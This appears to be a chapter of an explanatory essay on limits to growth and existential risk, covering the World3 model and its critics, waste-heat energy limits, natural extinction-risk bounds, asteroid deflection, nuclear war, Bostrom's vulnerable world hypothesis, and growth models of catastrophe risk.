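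## Industrial growth: the World3 model and the limit set by waste heat

Unlike Tikopia after its cyclones, the world as a whole has no outside supplier. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model called World3 to explore how long industrial growth could continue on a planet with finite land, ores and fuel. The team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote for the Club of Rome, an international circle of business people, officials and scientists. The book became a bestseller, and people have argued about it ever since.

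### How World3 works

World3 treats the world as a single country. It tracks population, capital (mostly factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution from 1900 to 2100, and calculates how each affects the others. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and factories produce output that is partly used to build more factories.

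In World3, the effects that slow growth arrive late. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) lists default settings in which pollution takes 20 years to do its damage and people take 20 years to notice a change in life expectancy. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they more than double in 20 years, so by the time a society feels the harm from one year's emissions, it is emitting over twice as much.

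The model's best-known scenario, the standard run, continues the behaviour of 1900–1970, and its economy fails because extracting resources takes a growing share of the world's capital. The share is only 5% while more than half of the original resources remain, but it climbs as the good deposits run out and reaches 50% when 30% of the resources are left.

Suppose that every 100 units of capital outside extraction produce 33 units of goods a year, and that machines last 15 years, so about 7% of all capital wears out annually. With 5% of capital in extraction, replacing worn-out machines takes about a fifth of output. With 50% in extraction it takes two-fifths, and with 70% it takes two-thirds. As this share rises, less output remains for fertiliser, hospitals and everything else that people consume. This resembles Tainter's account of Rome, in which provinces play the role that ore plays here.

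In the standard run, industrial output per head starts to fall steeply around 2015. Death rates rise from around 2020, and from around 2030 the population shrinks by half a billion each decade. Average living standards end up close to those of the early twentieth century. Meadows and colleagues presented this as one of a dozen scenarios and said that none was a prediction.

### Comparing the model with the real world

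Turner (2008) found that the standard run matched the data for 1970–2000 well, and Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) reached the same conclusion with data up to 2010. Population and food per head stayed close to the model, while carbon dioxide, which Turner used as a proxy for pollution, rose somewhat more slowly than in the model. The result for resources depended on the estimate of the Earth's original stock of fossil and nuclear fuel. An estimate of 60,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules) fitted the standard run, while 150,000 fitted a more hopeful scenario with rapid technical progress. The world now uses about 600 exajoules a year.

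Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared ten measures with four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the book. A scenario was the best fit for a measure if it came closest to the data and passed tests on both the measure's level and its recent rate of change.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome in the model | Measures it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Past behaviour continues | Resources run short and society collapses | 4 |
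| Doubled resources | The same, with twice the resources | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | The cost of the technology causes a moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The counts add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied. Herrington found that the two best-fitting scenarios, doubled resources and comprehensive technology, barely separate before 2020 but differ greatly afterwards. One more year of data could have changed which scenario fit best in some comparisons.

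Most of the levels in Herrington's comparison were within 20% of the real figures, but the rates of change matched much less well. Over the last five years of data, food per head and the death rate moved in the opposite direction from the real figures in all four scenarios. These are two of the measures that should show a collapse beginning, so this mismatch seems to me more important than the good match in levels.

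Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to fit the last 50 years more closely. This reduced the overall error by 18%, although the fit for food and human welfare got worse. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed between 2024 and 2030 because of a shortage of resources. But some of the best-fitting settings make no sense. The share of people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. These changes probably compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

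The search also could not determine the world's initial resource stock. When Nebel and colleagues repeated it from a starting value twice as large, it produced a different estimate with a slightly smaller error. If resource use grows by 3% a year, doubling the initial stock postpones exhaustion by at most 23 years and changes almost nothing beforehand. Meadows and colleagues were therefore right that a larger stock delays exhaustion only briefly when use grows exponentially. For the same reason, a model's close fit to data from the growth years cannot show how large the stock is or whether growth is about to end.

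The main test of the model is whether its predicted turning point arrives, and so far it has done badly. When Turner dated the start of collapse to about 2015, the economist John Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, asked whether anyone would predict that world industrial output per head would fall by 5% or more at about that time and then continue to decline sharply. No such decline came. Nebel and colleagues saw slower growth in industrial production by 2023 but no turning point. Their curve implied a marked slump by 2025, but *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) finds that world vehicle production does not follow it. Vehicles are only one product, but an industrial slump would probably show up there early.

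Defenders can fairly reply that such a coarse model was never meant to date events to within a decade. Turner also answers the older complaint that small changes in the model's settings produce very different futures. Critics in the 1970s changed three industrial settings by 10% and appeared to avoid the collapse. When Turner repeated the change, the collapse still came, some decades later. This supports the claim that overshoot is built into the model's structure, but it is not evidence that the real economy has the same structure.

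### Prices, substitution and invention

The economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in 1973. He was responding to *World Dynamics* (1971), in which Jay Forrester of MIT presented the forerunner of World3. Nordhaus objected that Forrester's equations rested on very little data and left out prices, substitution and technical progress.

In a market, a shortage of copper raises its price. Mines can then afford to work poorer ores, scrap dealers collect more old wire, and manufacturers switch to aluminium or optical fibre. Higher prices also reward anyone who invents a way to do without copper. Scarcity would therefore raise costs gradually, and people would start adjusting long before the good deposits ran out.

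Economists often model output as Y = A·K^a·L^b·R^c, where A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour and R is the resources used each year. If c is 0.05, a 2% annual fall in resource use slows output growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. Technical progress of 1% a year adds ten times as much growth as that. If resource use shrinks by 2% every year, the total ever used is only about 50 times the first year's use, so a stock equal to 50 years of present consumption would last for ever.

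The formula gives this result because it assumes that capital can always replace resources, however little of them is left. That can't be true at the extreme, because lifting water or smelting iron takes a minimum amount of energy. World3's standard run errs in the other direction by tying resource use much more tightly to output. The dispute is mainly about which assumption is closer to the truth over the next century.

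Forrester, Low and Mass replied at length to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Bardi, who wrote a history of the controversy, treats the attack on Forrester as an attack on World3 as well. Turner thinks that Nordhaus, in a later critique, judged single equations and ignored the feedbacks between them. Turner also argues that the model doesn't need prices because its settings already reflect how economies responded to scarcity in the past. This is a weak reply because the settings come from 1900–1970, a period without a global shortage like the one in the standard run.

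Herrington's answers are better. Robert Solow, another Nobel-winning economist, had expected the public to demand higher taxes on resources as they grew scarce. Governments still subsidise fossil fuels by about 6.5% of world output, on an estimate that includes the unpaid cost of pollution. Herrington also points out that critics who ask for more technology overlook the scenario that has it. In the 2004 version, technology improves by 4% a year, but output and welfare still decline because the technology becomes so expensive. This result depends on the modellers' cost assumptions. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues more generally that the scenarios are designed so that every path based on growth ends in collapse, under capitalism or socialism.

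Events have mostly supported Nordhaus's view on resources. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the 1972 book, has accepted that fossil fuels turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted the model to data for 1995–2012, found that people had invested more in cutting pollution and raising farm yields than the model's doubled-resources scenario assumes.

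Pollution is a harder case for him, because nobody owns the atmosphere and most emitters pay nothing to use it. By the early 1990s many environmental economists thought long-run limits on growth were more likely to come from market failures like this than from a shortage of materials. The doubled-resources scenario, in which pollution causes the collapse, is therefore harder to dismiss than the more famous standard run.

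Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought that both camps were arguing over the wrong question. In Gordon's view, ultimate limits indisputably exist, while imminent ones are "unproven and unprovable". At least one ultimate limit, the one set by waste heat, is simple to calculate.

### The limit set by heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it first moves a car or lights a room. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so it adds to the heat arriving from the Sun. Better prices and cleaner fuels, including fusion, would not remove this problem.

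The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, worked out how much energy the planet could stand, as part of a wider forecast about the future of civilisations. The Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating as much energy as it takes in, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, T. For small changes, this means that

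ΔP/P = 4 × ΔT/T

where P is the power radiated. Von Hoerner judged that a rise of about 1 °C was the most the Earth could take without severe changes in sea level, cloud and rainfall. With T at roughly 300 K, that is a rise of 0.3% in temperature and so 1.2% in radiated power. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of 1.74 × 10^17 watts, and 1.2% of this is 2.1 × 10^15 watts.

The world was then using 6.6 × 10^12 watts, so energy use could grow by a factor of 317 before reaching the limit. At a constant growth rate g, that would take ln(317)/g years. At 7% a year, it would take 82 years, and the world would reach the limit in the 2050s.

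*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the world's energy use in 2022 as 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10^13 watts. That is three times von Hoerner's figure but still only about a hundredth of his limit. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach that limit in about 230 years (ln(105)/0.02), or roughly the year 2255.

Two corrections bring the date forward. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so the heat people add should be compared with the 70% it absorbs. This lowers the limit to about 1.5 × 10^15 watts, which the world would reach about 18 years sooner. Warming also melts ice and puts more water vapour into the air, and climate scientists expect such feedbacks to multiply the initial warming by two or three. That would bring the date forward by another 35 to 55 years, so warming from waste heat would reach 1 °C between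 about 2180 and 2200.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial*, updated von Hoerner's work and found that direct heating would become a substantial part of climate change by about 2260. The agreement with 2255 is a coincidence, because they assumed both faster growth, 2.6% a year, and a much higher threshold, 10^16 watts, which would warm the planet by nearly 6 °C even without feedbacks. With 2% growth, energy use would reach that threshold in about 2330.

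They also considered a rise of 12 °C, at which heat stress could make much of the planet unbearable for humans. Reaching it would take about 2.2 × 10^16 watts from sources such as nuclear power, or 6.9 × 10^16 watts if all the energy came from sunlight. The table gives the time to reach each limit from present energy use, rounded to the nearest ten years and ignoring feedbacks.

| Yearly growth in energy use | 1 °C (von Hoerner's limit) | 12 °C, no solar power | 12 °C, solar power only |
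|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 930 years | 1,400 years | 1,630 years |
| 1% | 470 years | 700 years | 810 years |
| 2% | 230 years | 350 years | 410 years |
| 7% | 70 years | 100 years | 120 years |

The growth rate matters far more than anything else in the calculation. At 2% a year, halving the heat released by each useful task postpones any of these limits by only 35 years, and cutting it to a tenth postpones them by 115 years. Halving the growth rate doubles the time taken to reach them.

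Balbi and Lingam apply the same reasoning to any planet like the Earth. They take 6 °C of warming as the threshold for a collapse of biodiversity, and about 42 °C as the point at which a planet may start to lose its water to space. At about 1% growth a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. They acknowledge that growth might end in a collapse short of extinction, after which a smaller society could last much longer. That seems more likely to me than steady 1% growth until the oceans are lost, since a society that had warmed its planet by 10 °C would probably struggle to keep its power stations running.

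### Why the limit may never bind

Greenhouse gases will have caused far more warming than waste heat long before waste heat becomes a serious problem. Balbi and Lingam estimate today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added. Burning a tonne of coal releases its heat once, but the carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries. If waste heat grew by 2% a year, it would take about 210 years to match the effect of the greenhouse gases already added.

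Waste heat already warms large, dense cities noticeably, and climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam cite suggest that by 2100 it could add about half a degree across the continental United States and western Europe.

Growth in energy use has also slowed, though by less than some comparisons suggest. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* contrasts von Hoerner's growth rate of 7% with about 2% in recent analyses, but his figure was for Western countries during a boom. Mullan and Haqq-Misra put worldwide growth at 2.6% a year over 1850–2015 and 2.0% since 1975. They also show that a curve levelling off at about three times today's use fits the historical data adequately. By the formula above, the waste heat from that level of use would warm the Earth by about 0.04 °C.

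Population growth is unlikely to make up the difference. If the population levelled off at ten billion, each person would have to use 210 kilowatts, about twenty times what an American uses now, to reach von Hoerner's limit. It is hard to see what people would use so much energy for, although people in 1800 could not have foreseen most present uses either.

Switching to sunlight would help as well. Solar panels use energy that was coming to the Earth anyway, so they add heat only when they are darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient collector adds about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it captures, compared with a full watt for nuclear or fossil energy. Real panels add more. If 100 watts of sunlight fall on a panel that reflects 10 and turns 20 into electricity, in a desert that used to reflect 30, the site absorbs 20 watts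 more than before, so each watt of electricity adds a watt of heat. A nuclear station adds about three watts for each watt of electricity, because it wastes around two-thirds of its heat. Over dark ground or sea, the panel would add almost nothing. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power add no heat directly, but nobody knows whether they could supply an economy that kept growing.

A society could also offset some of its waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. This would leave less sunlight for solar panels, and the society would have to keep the system running.

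### Leaving the planet

Moving industry into space would avoid the heat limit, because factories there could radiate their heat away from the Earth. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* calls the next ceiling a luminosity limit, the most energy a civilisation can gather from starlight within the region it can reach. The idea builds on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The Sun's whole output is about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, twenty trillion times what the world uses now. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that amount in about 1,500 years. No civilisation could fully reach the limit, because some energy is always lost in converting it to useful work.

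A civilisation might exceed that ceiling by drawing energy from a star's mass instead of its light. Some dense stars pull matter off a close companion, and the matter releases energy as it falls in. The philosopher Clément Vidal has suggested that a few of these pairs could be living or technological systems, but there is no evidence that any are. White dwarfs that pull in matter this way release about 20,000 times as much energy in a year as the Sun gives out as light.

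Finite mass also limits growth. Converting the entire Sun into energy with perfect efficiency would support 2% annual growth in energy use for less than 3,000 years. Exponential growth in energy use therefore has to stop within a few thousand years unless people spread to other stars, and even then they could not spread fast enough to sustain it for long. This limit does not determine how soon growth will stop or whether people will choose to stop it.

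### Planets and populations that change each other

In *The Anthropocene Generalized* (2018), the astrophysicist Adam Frank and colleagues modelled how a civilisation and its planet might change together. They adapted the kind of equations economists had used for Easter Island, replacing the forest with the condition of a whole planet. In the model, using energy helps the population grow, but it also pushes the planet away from the conditions that suit the population, which raises deaths. The civilisation can switch from an energy source that harms the planet a great deal, such as fossil fuel, to one that harms it less, such as sunlight.

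The simulated civilisations followed a few typical paths. In a die-off, the population overshoots and then falls, in some cases by about 70%, before settling at a level the planet can support. In a steady state, the population levels off without a crash, usually because the civilisation changed its energy source early enough. In a collapse, the population falls steeply to nothing or nearly nothing. Some populations collapsed even after switching to the cleaner source. They seemed to stabilise for a while, but the switch came too late because feedbacks were already changing the planet, much as melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight.

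The late collapse is the most useful result, because it can happen even if nobody is ignorant or stubborn at the end. World3 produces something similar through its 20-year delays. But Frank and colleagues used very simple equations and chose the values to explore what could happen, since nobody can measure them for a planet other than our own. The share of simulated civilisations that collapse therefore can't be used to estimate the odds for a real one. For the Earth, the important unknown is how much warming would set off changes that continue after emissions stop.

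## Nuclear weapons and asteroid defence: does technology raise or lower the risk?

Waste heat would take centuries to become dangerous, but a nuclear war could begin this year. Technology also lowers some risks, because a society with telescopes, vaccines and rockets can protect itself from disasters that its ancestors could not prevent. Weighing these effects requires a rough estimate of how much risk nature posed before these technologies existed.

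### How dangerous is nature?

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated a limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If that risk were a constant 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−13.8), about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be exp(−2.3), or one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. These limits include natural dangers that nobody has thought of, since our ancestors survived those too.

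Only survivors can make this calculation, but that seriously biases it only if science could not have come early. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that looks back will find at least 200,000 years of survival behind it, however dangerous its world. Suppose instead that science arrived by chance after a million years on average, and that natural disasters wiped out species like ours after 1,000 years on average. Very few species would reach science, and those that did would typically get there within about 1,000 years, because hardly any would last longer. Their histories would be much shorter than ours. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the one-in-a-million limit by only about a fifth, however slowly science tends to arrive.

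If science always took 195,000 years, however, only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and we would have had a 70% chance of surviving them at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed timetable is implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only moderate evidence, since art is not science. But farming, which science probably depended on, arose independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which fits a timetable better than chance.

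Better support comes from records that don't depend on our survival. The highest estimate cited for mammals implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Fossils suggest that other human-like species typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may come every 17,000 years, which is close to the limit. But communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the last two million years, some 74,000 years ago.

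All of this concerns extinction, but a technological civilisation may be much easier to end than the human species. An eruption that occurs on average every 17,000 years has a 0.6% chance of happening in any century, and nobody knows whether global farming and trade would survive it. By the one-in-ten standard, industrial society's record of some 250 years shows only that its yearly risk of collapse from all causes is probably below 1 in 110.

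### Finding and moving asteroids

Asteroids are the clearest case of technology making people safer from a natural danger. By about 2011 astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of the known ones will hit the Earth in the next century. This shows that the present century is safer than the long-run average, although finding asteroids doesn't change their paths.

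Changing an asteroid's path is hard, but NASA did it in September 2022 by crashing DART, a spacecraft weighing about 580 kg, into Dimorphos, a 150-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, about 3.6 times what the spacecraft's own momentum would have caused, because the impact threw rock backwards and the recoil added to the push.

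A small push can make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early enough. Pushing an asteroid along its direction of travel also changes the length of its orbit, so its position shifts at about three times the change in speed. A change of 2.7 millimetres per second would shift it by the Earth's radius in about 25 years. But an asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same shift would take 300 such spacecraft, or over 7,000 years with only one. DART tested a defence against asteroids that could destroy a city or a region, not the much larger ones that could threaten the human species.

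If the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 87,000, then technology that removed every one of those causes would lower the total yearly risk by less than that. A single new danger from technology could easily cancel this reduction.

### Nuclear war

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cannot offer a comparable guarantee for nuclear weapons, because our ancestors never faced them, but they do offer a rough comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural risk. However, 1962 was probably the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, and the one in a thousand is only an assumption.

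Nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but this record is too short to be reassuring. By the one-in-ten standard, it rules out a yearly risk above about 3%, but a yearly risk of 1% would have given a 46% chance of avoiding war for this long. The objection that only survivors can observe such a record matters less here, because most nuclear wars would leave some people alive.

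Accounts of near misses suggest that luck has played some part in avoiding nuclear war. In 1962, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine near Cuba. Its officers considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly talked the captain out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Historians still disagree about how close either episode came to war.

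Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, how much sunlight it would block, and how crops, fisheries and livestock would respond. If a war between the United States and Russia sent up 150 million tonnes of soot, the world's crops would supply about 90% fewer calories within three or four years. More than 5 billion people could die, about 360 million of them from the explosions. A large war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

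These totals are probably towards the high end. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. Scientists also dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for long. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and most of the smoke stayed too low. Other climate scientists replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little to burn.

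Even the worst of Xia's scenarios would leave more than a billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, to end the species. Nuclear war is therefore a much greater threat to technological civilisation than to humanity's existence.

Arsenals have shrunk from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but most of the agreements that limited them have ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, although Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, blames the American wish for a "better" agreement that would include China. At a summit in Shenzhen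 on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient". The three countries made the same declaration in 2022, and have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing any cuts.

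### Bostrom's urn

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He expects that enough people would use such bombs, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, to destroy many cities, and that no government could keep the method secret for long. In his view, humanity was lucky, because nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

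Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the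 world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The larger nuclear wars in Xia's study would easily meet this definition.

A black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, could be dangerous even if only governments had it, because it might reward them for striking first. In the 1950s American war plans leaned towards a pre-emptive attack in any crisis, and this changed only when each side had weapons that could survive one, above all missiles on submarines that the enemy couldn't find. Technology therefore made nuclear war less likely in this respect, although a way of tracking submarines could reverse that. Another kind of black ball would tempt millions of people to do individually harmless things that together cause ruin, as a much worse form of global warming would.

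Devastation might also come by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Bostrom thinks it fortunate that they made their mistake in this calculation and not the earlier one. For some experiments, evidence from nature is a better safeguard than calculation. Max Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), point out that cosmic rays already produce collisions like those in particle accelerators. They put the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth at no more than one in a trillion a year. Their argument avoids survivorship bias because it uses the Earth's fairly late formation. If nature often destroyed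 planets, most observers would live on ones that formed earlier.

Critics have objected that Bostrom's urn treats each invention separately, when a vaccine can make an engineered virus much less dangerous. The physicist David Deutsch had argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that holding back knowledge is itself dangerous, because people will need it against threats they can't foresee. Bostrom accepts that a protective technology can end a vulnerability, but notes that there may never be one against nuclear weapons. In 2020 David Manheim argued that the urn also leaves out the danger that an increasingly complex and interdependent civilisation might break down without drawing a black ball. His argument is similar to the accounts of Tainter and of the Bronze Age trade network.

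The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because no number of white balls can prove that there is no black one. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that it is false, but the remedies he considers are far-reaching. He thinks that halting invention or changing human motives holds little promise, which leaves near-total surveillance of individuals and some form of effective global governance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a response essay, takes Bostrom to be arguing for greater state power, although Bostrom says that his argument does not settle whether surveillance or world government would be desirable overall.

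Forecasters disagree widely about how dangerous new technology is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, once such pathogens become possible. The estimate is about 1 in 4,400 from specialists' forecasts and 1 in 625,000 from those of superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The specialists' figure is three times the most cautious limit on all natural risks combined, while the superforecasters' is well below even the 1-in-87,000 limit.

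### The condition for lasting indefinitely

People could draw from an urn for ever without drawing a black ball, provided the danger of each draw falls quickly enough. The chance of lasting for ever is exp(−X), where X is the total of all future risk, so it is above zero only if X is finite.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100. The table uses this figure as the risk for the first century.

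| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1 in 6, 1 in 12, 1 in 18, 1 in 24… | 60% | 41% | 19% | Zero |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Halves each century, but never below 0.1% | 70% | 64% | 1 in 31,000 | Zero |

When the risk halves every century, the total is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 and so on, which never exceeds 1/3. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries. In the second row the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. A small permanent risk makes little difference for thousands of years but is eventually fatal.

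The condition covers only the dangers that a civilisation creates for itself. Some natural risk would remain, so no civilisation would last for ever. With a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a civilisation whose self-created risk halved every century would face more danger from nature than from itself after about a thousand years.

### Growing rich enough to be safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason why the risk might fall quickly enough. In their model the level of technology, A, sets the most that a society could consume. It actually consumes C = Ax, where x lies between 0 and 1, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning dangerous processes. The yearly hazard is

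δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger, and δ̄ is a constant.

A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time while giving less weight to the distant future. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner gives up none and the hazard of catastrophe rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner gives up more and more consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality followed one.

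In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever from today is about 65%. However, the model requires enormous sacrifices of consumption. Technology grows by 2% a year, while the share of potential output that people consume eventually falls by 1.2% a year. After two centuries at that rate, starting from no sacrifice, people would consume only 9% of what they could produce, though they would still be about five times better off than at the start. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures taken partly for other reasons.

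The result depends on how quickly the worth of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which the model measures with γ. At γ = 1.5, the value used in the illustration, doubling someone's consumption cuts the worth of an extra unit to about a third. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to avoid eventual catastrophe, for the same reason as in the second row of the table. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a fixed level and catastrophe is certain. Most economists' estimates of γ are above 1.

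A society must also be able to reduce the hazard while keeping its consumption the same. If β is no larger than α, it can't, so it must either let consumption shrink towards nothing or face certain catastrophe. In the earliest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe could also be unavoidable if a larger economy raised the risk strongly and research quickly became less productive.

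Technology must also keep growing fast enough, which with the settings in the illustration means faster than the fifth power of time. Steady percentage growth easily meets this condition, but adding the same amount of technology every year would not. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. That holds for dangers that come from having a technology, since faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. If the danger comes from making each discovery, as in Bostrom's urn, the effect of faster growth is ambiguous, and stopping growth entirely would be safest.

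The hardest assumption to accept is that one planner chooses well for the whole world. In a discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they become. Nuclear history partly supports this. The United States and Russia are both much richer than they were in 1962, and both are modernising their arsenals without a treaty. They also dismantled most of their warheads after the Cold War, but probably more because their rivalry eased than because their incomes rose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also considers hazards that rise with consumption, either steadily or up to a ceiling. Growth never makes the world safe in these cases because the formula includes no safety effort.

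### Will the risk fall far enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions the idea of a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

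Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this hope too vague to support the very large fall in risk that their argument needs. Greater wisdom might mean political unity, with one government protecting everyone instead of each nation protecting itself. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments protect by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

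He considers the growth model one of the best arguments for a safer future but doubts that it works. The draft he criticised made consumption the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model ties the hazard directly to technology, which they think answers this criticism. His other objections still apply. Safety benefits every country whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and politicians who face frequent elections have little reason to protect the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

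Thorstad adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous. He cites Ord's worry that people would use asteroid deflection technology for mining or war, and might be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. A push as small as DART's could turn an asteroid into a weapon only if it was already due to pass close to the Earth, and probably only after years of waiting. The worry applies more to future methods powerful enough to move the large asteroids that could cause human extinction.

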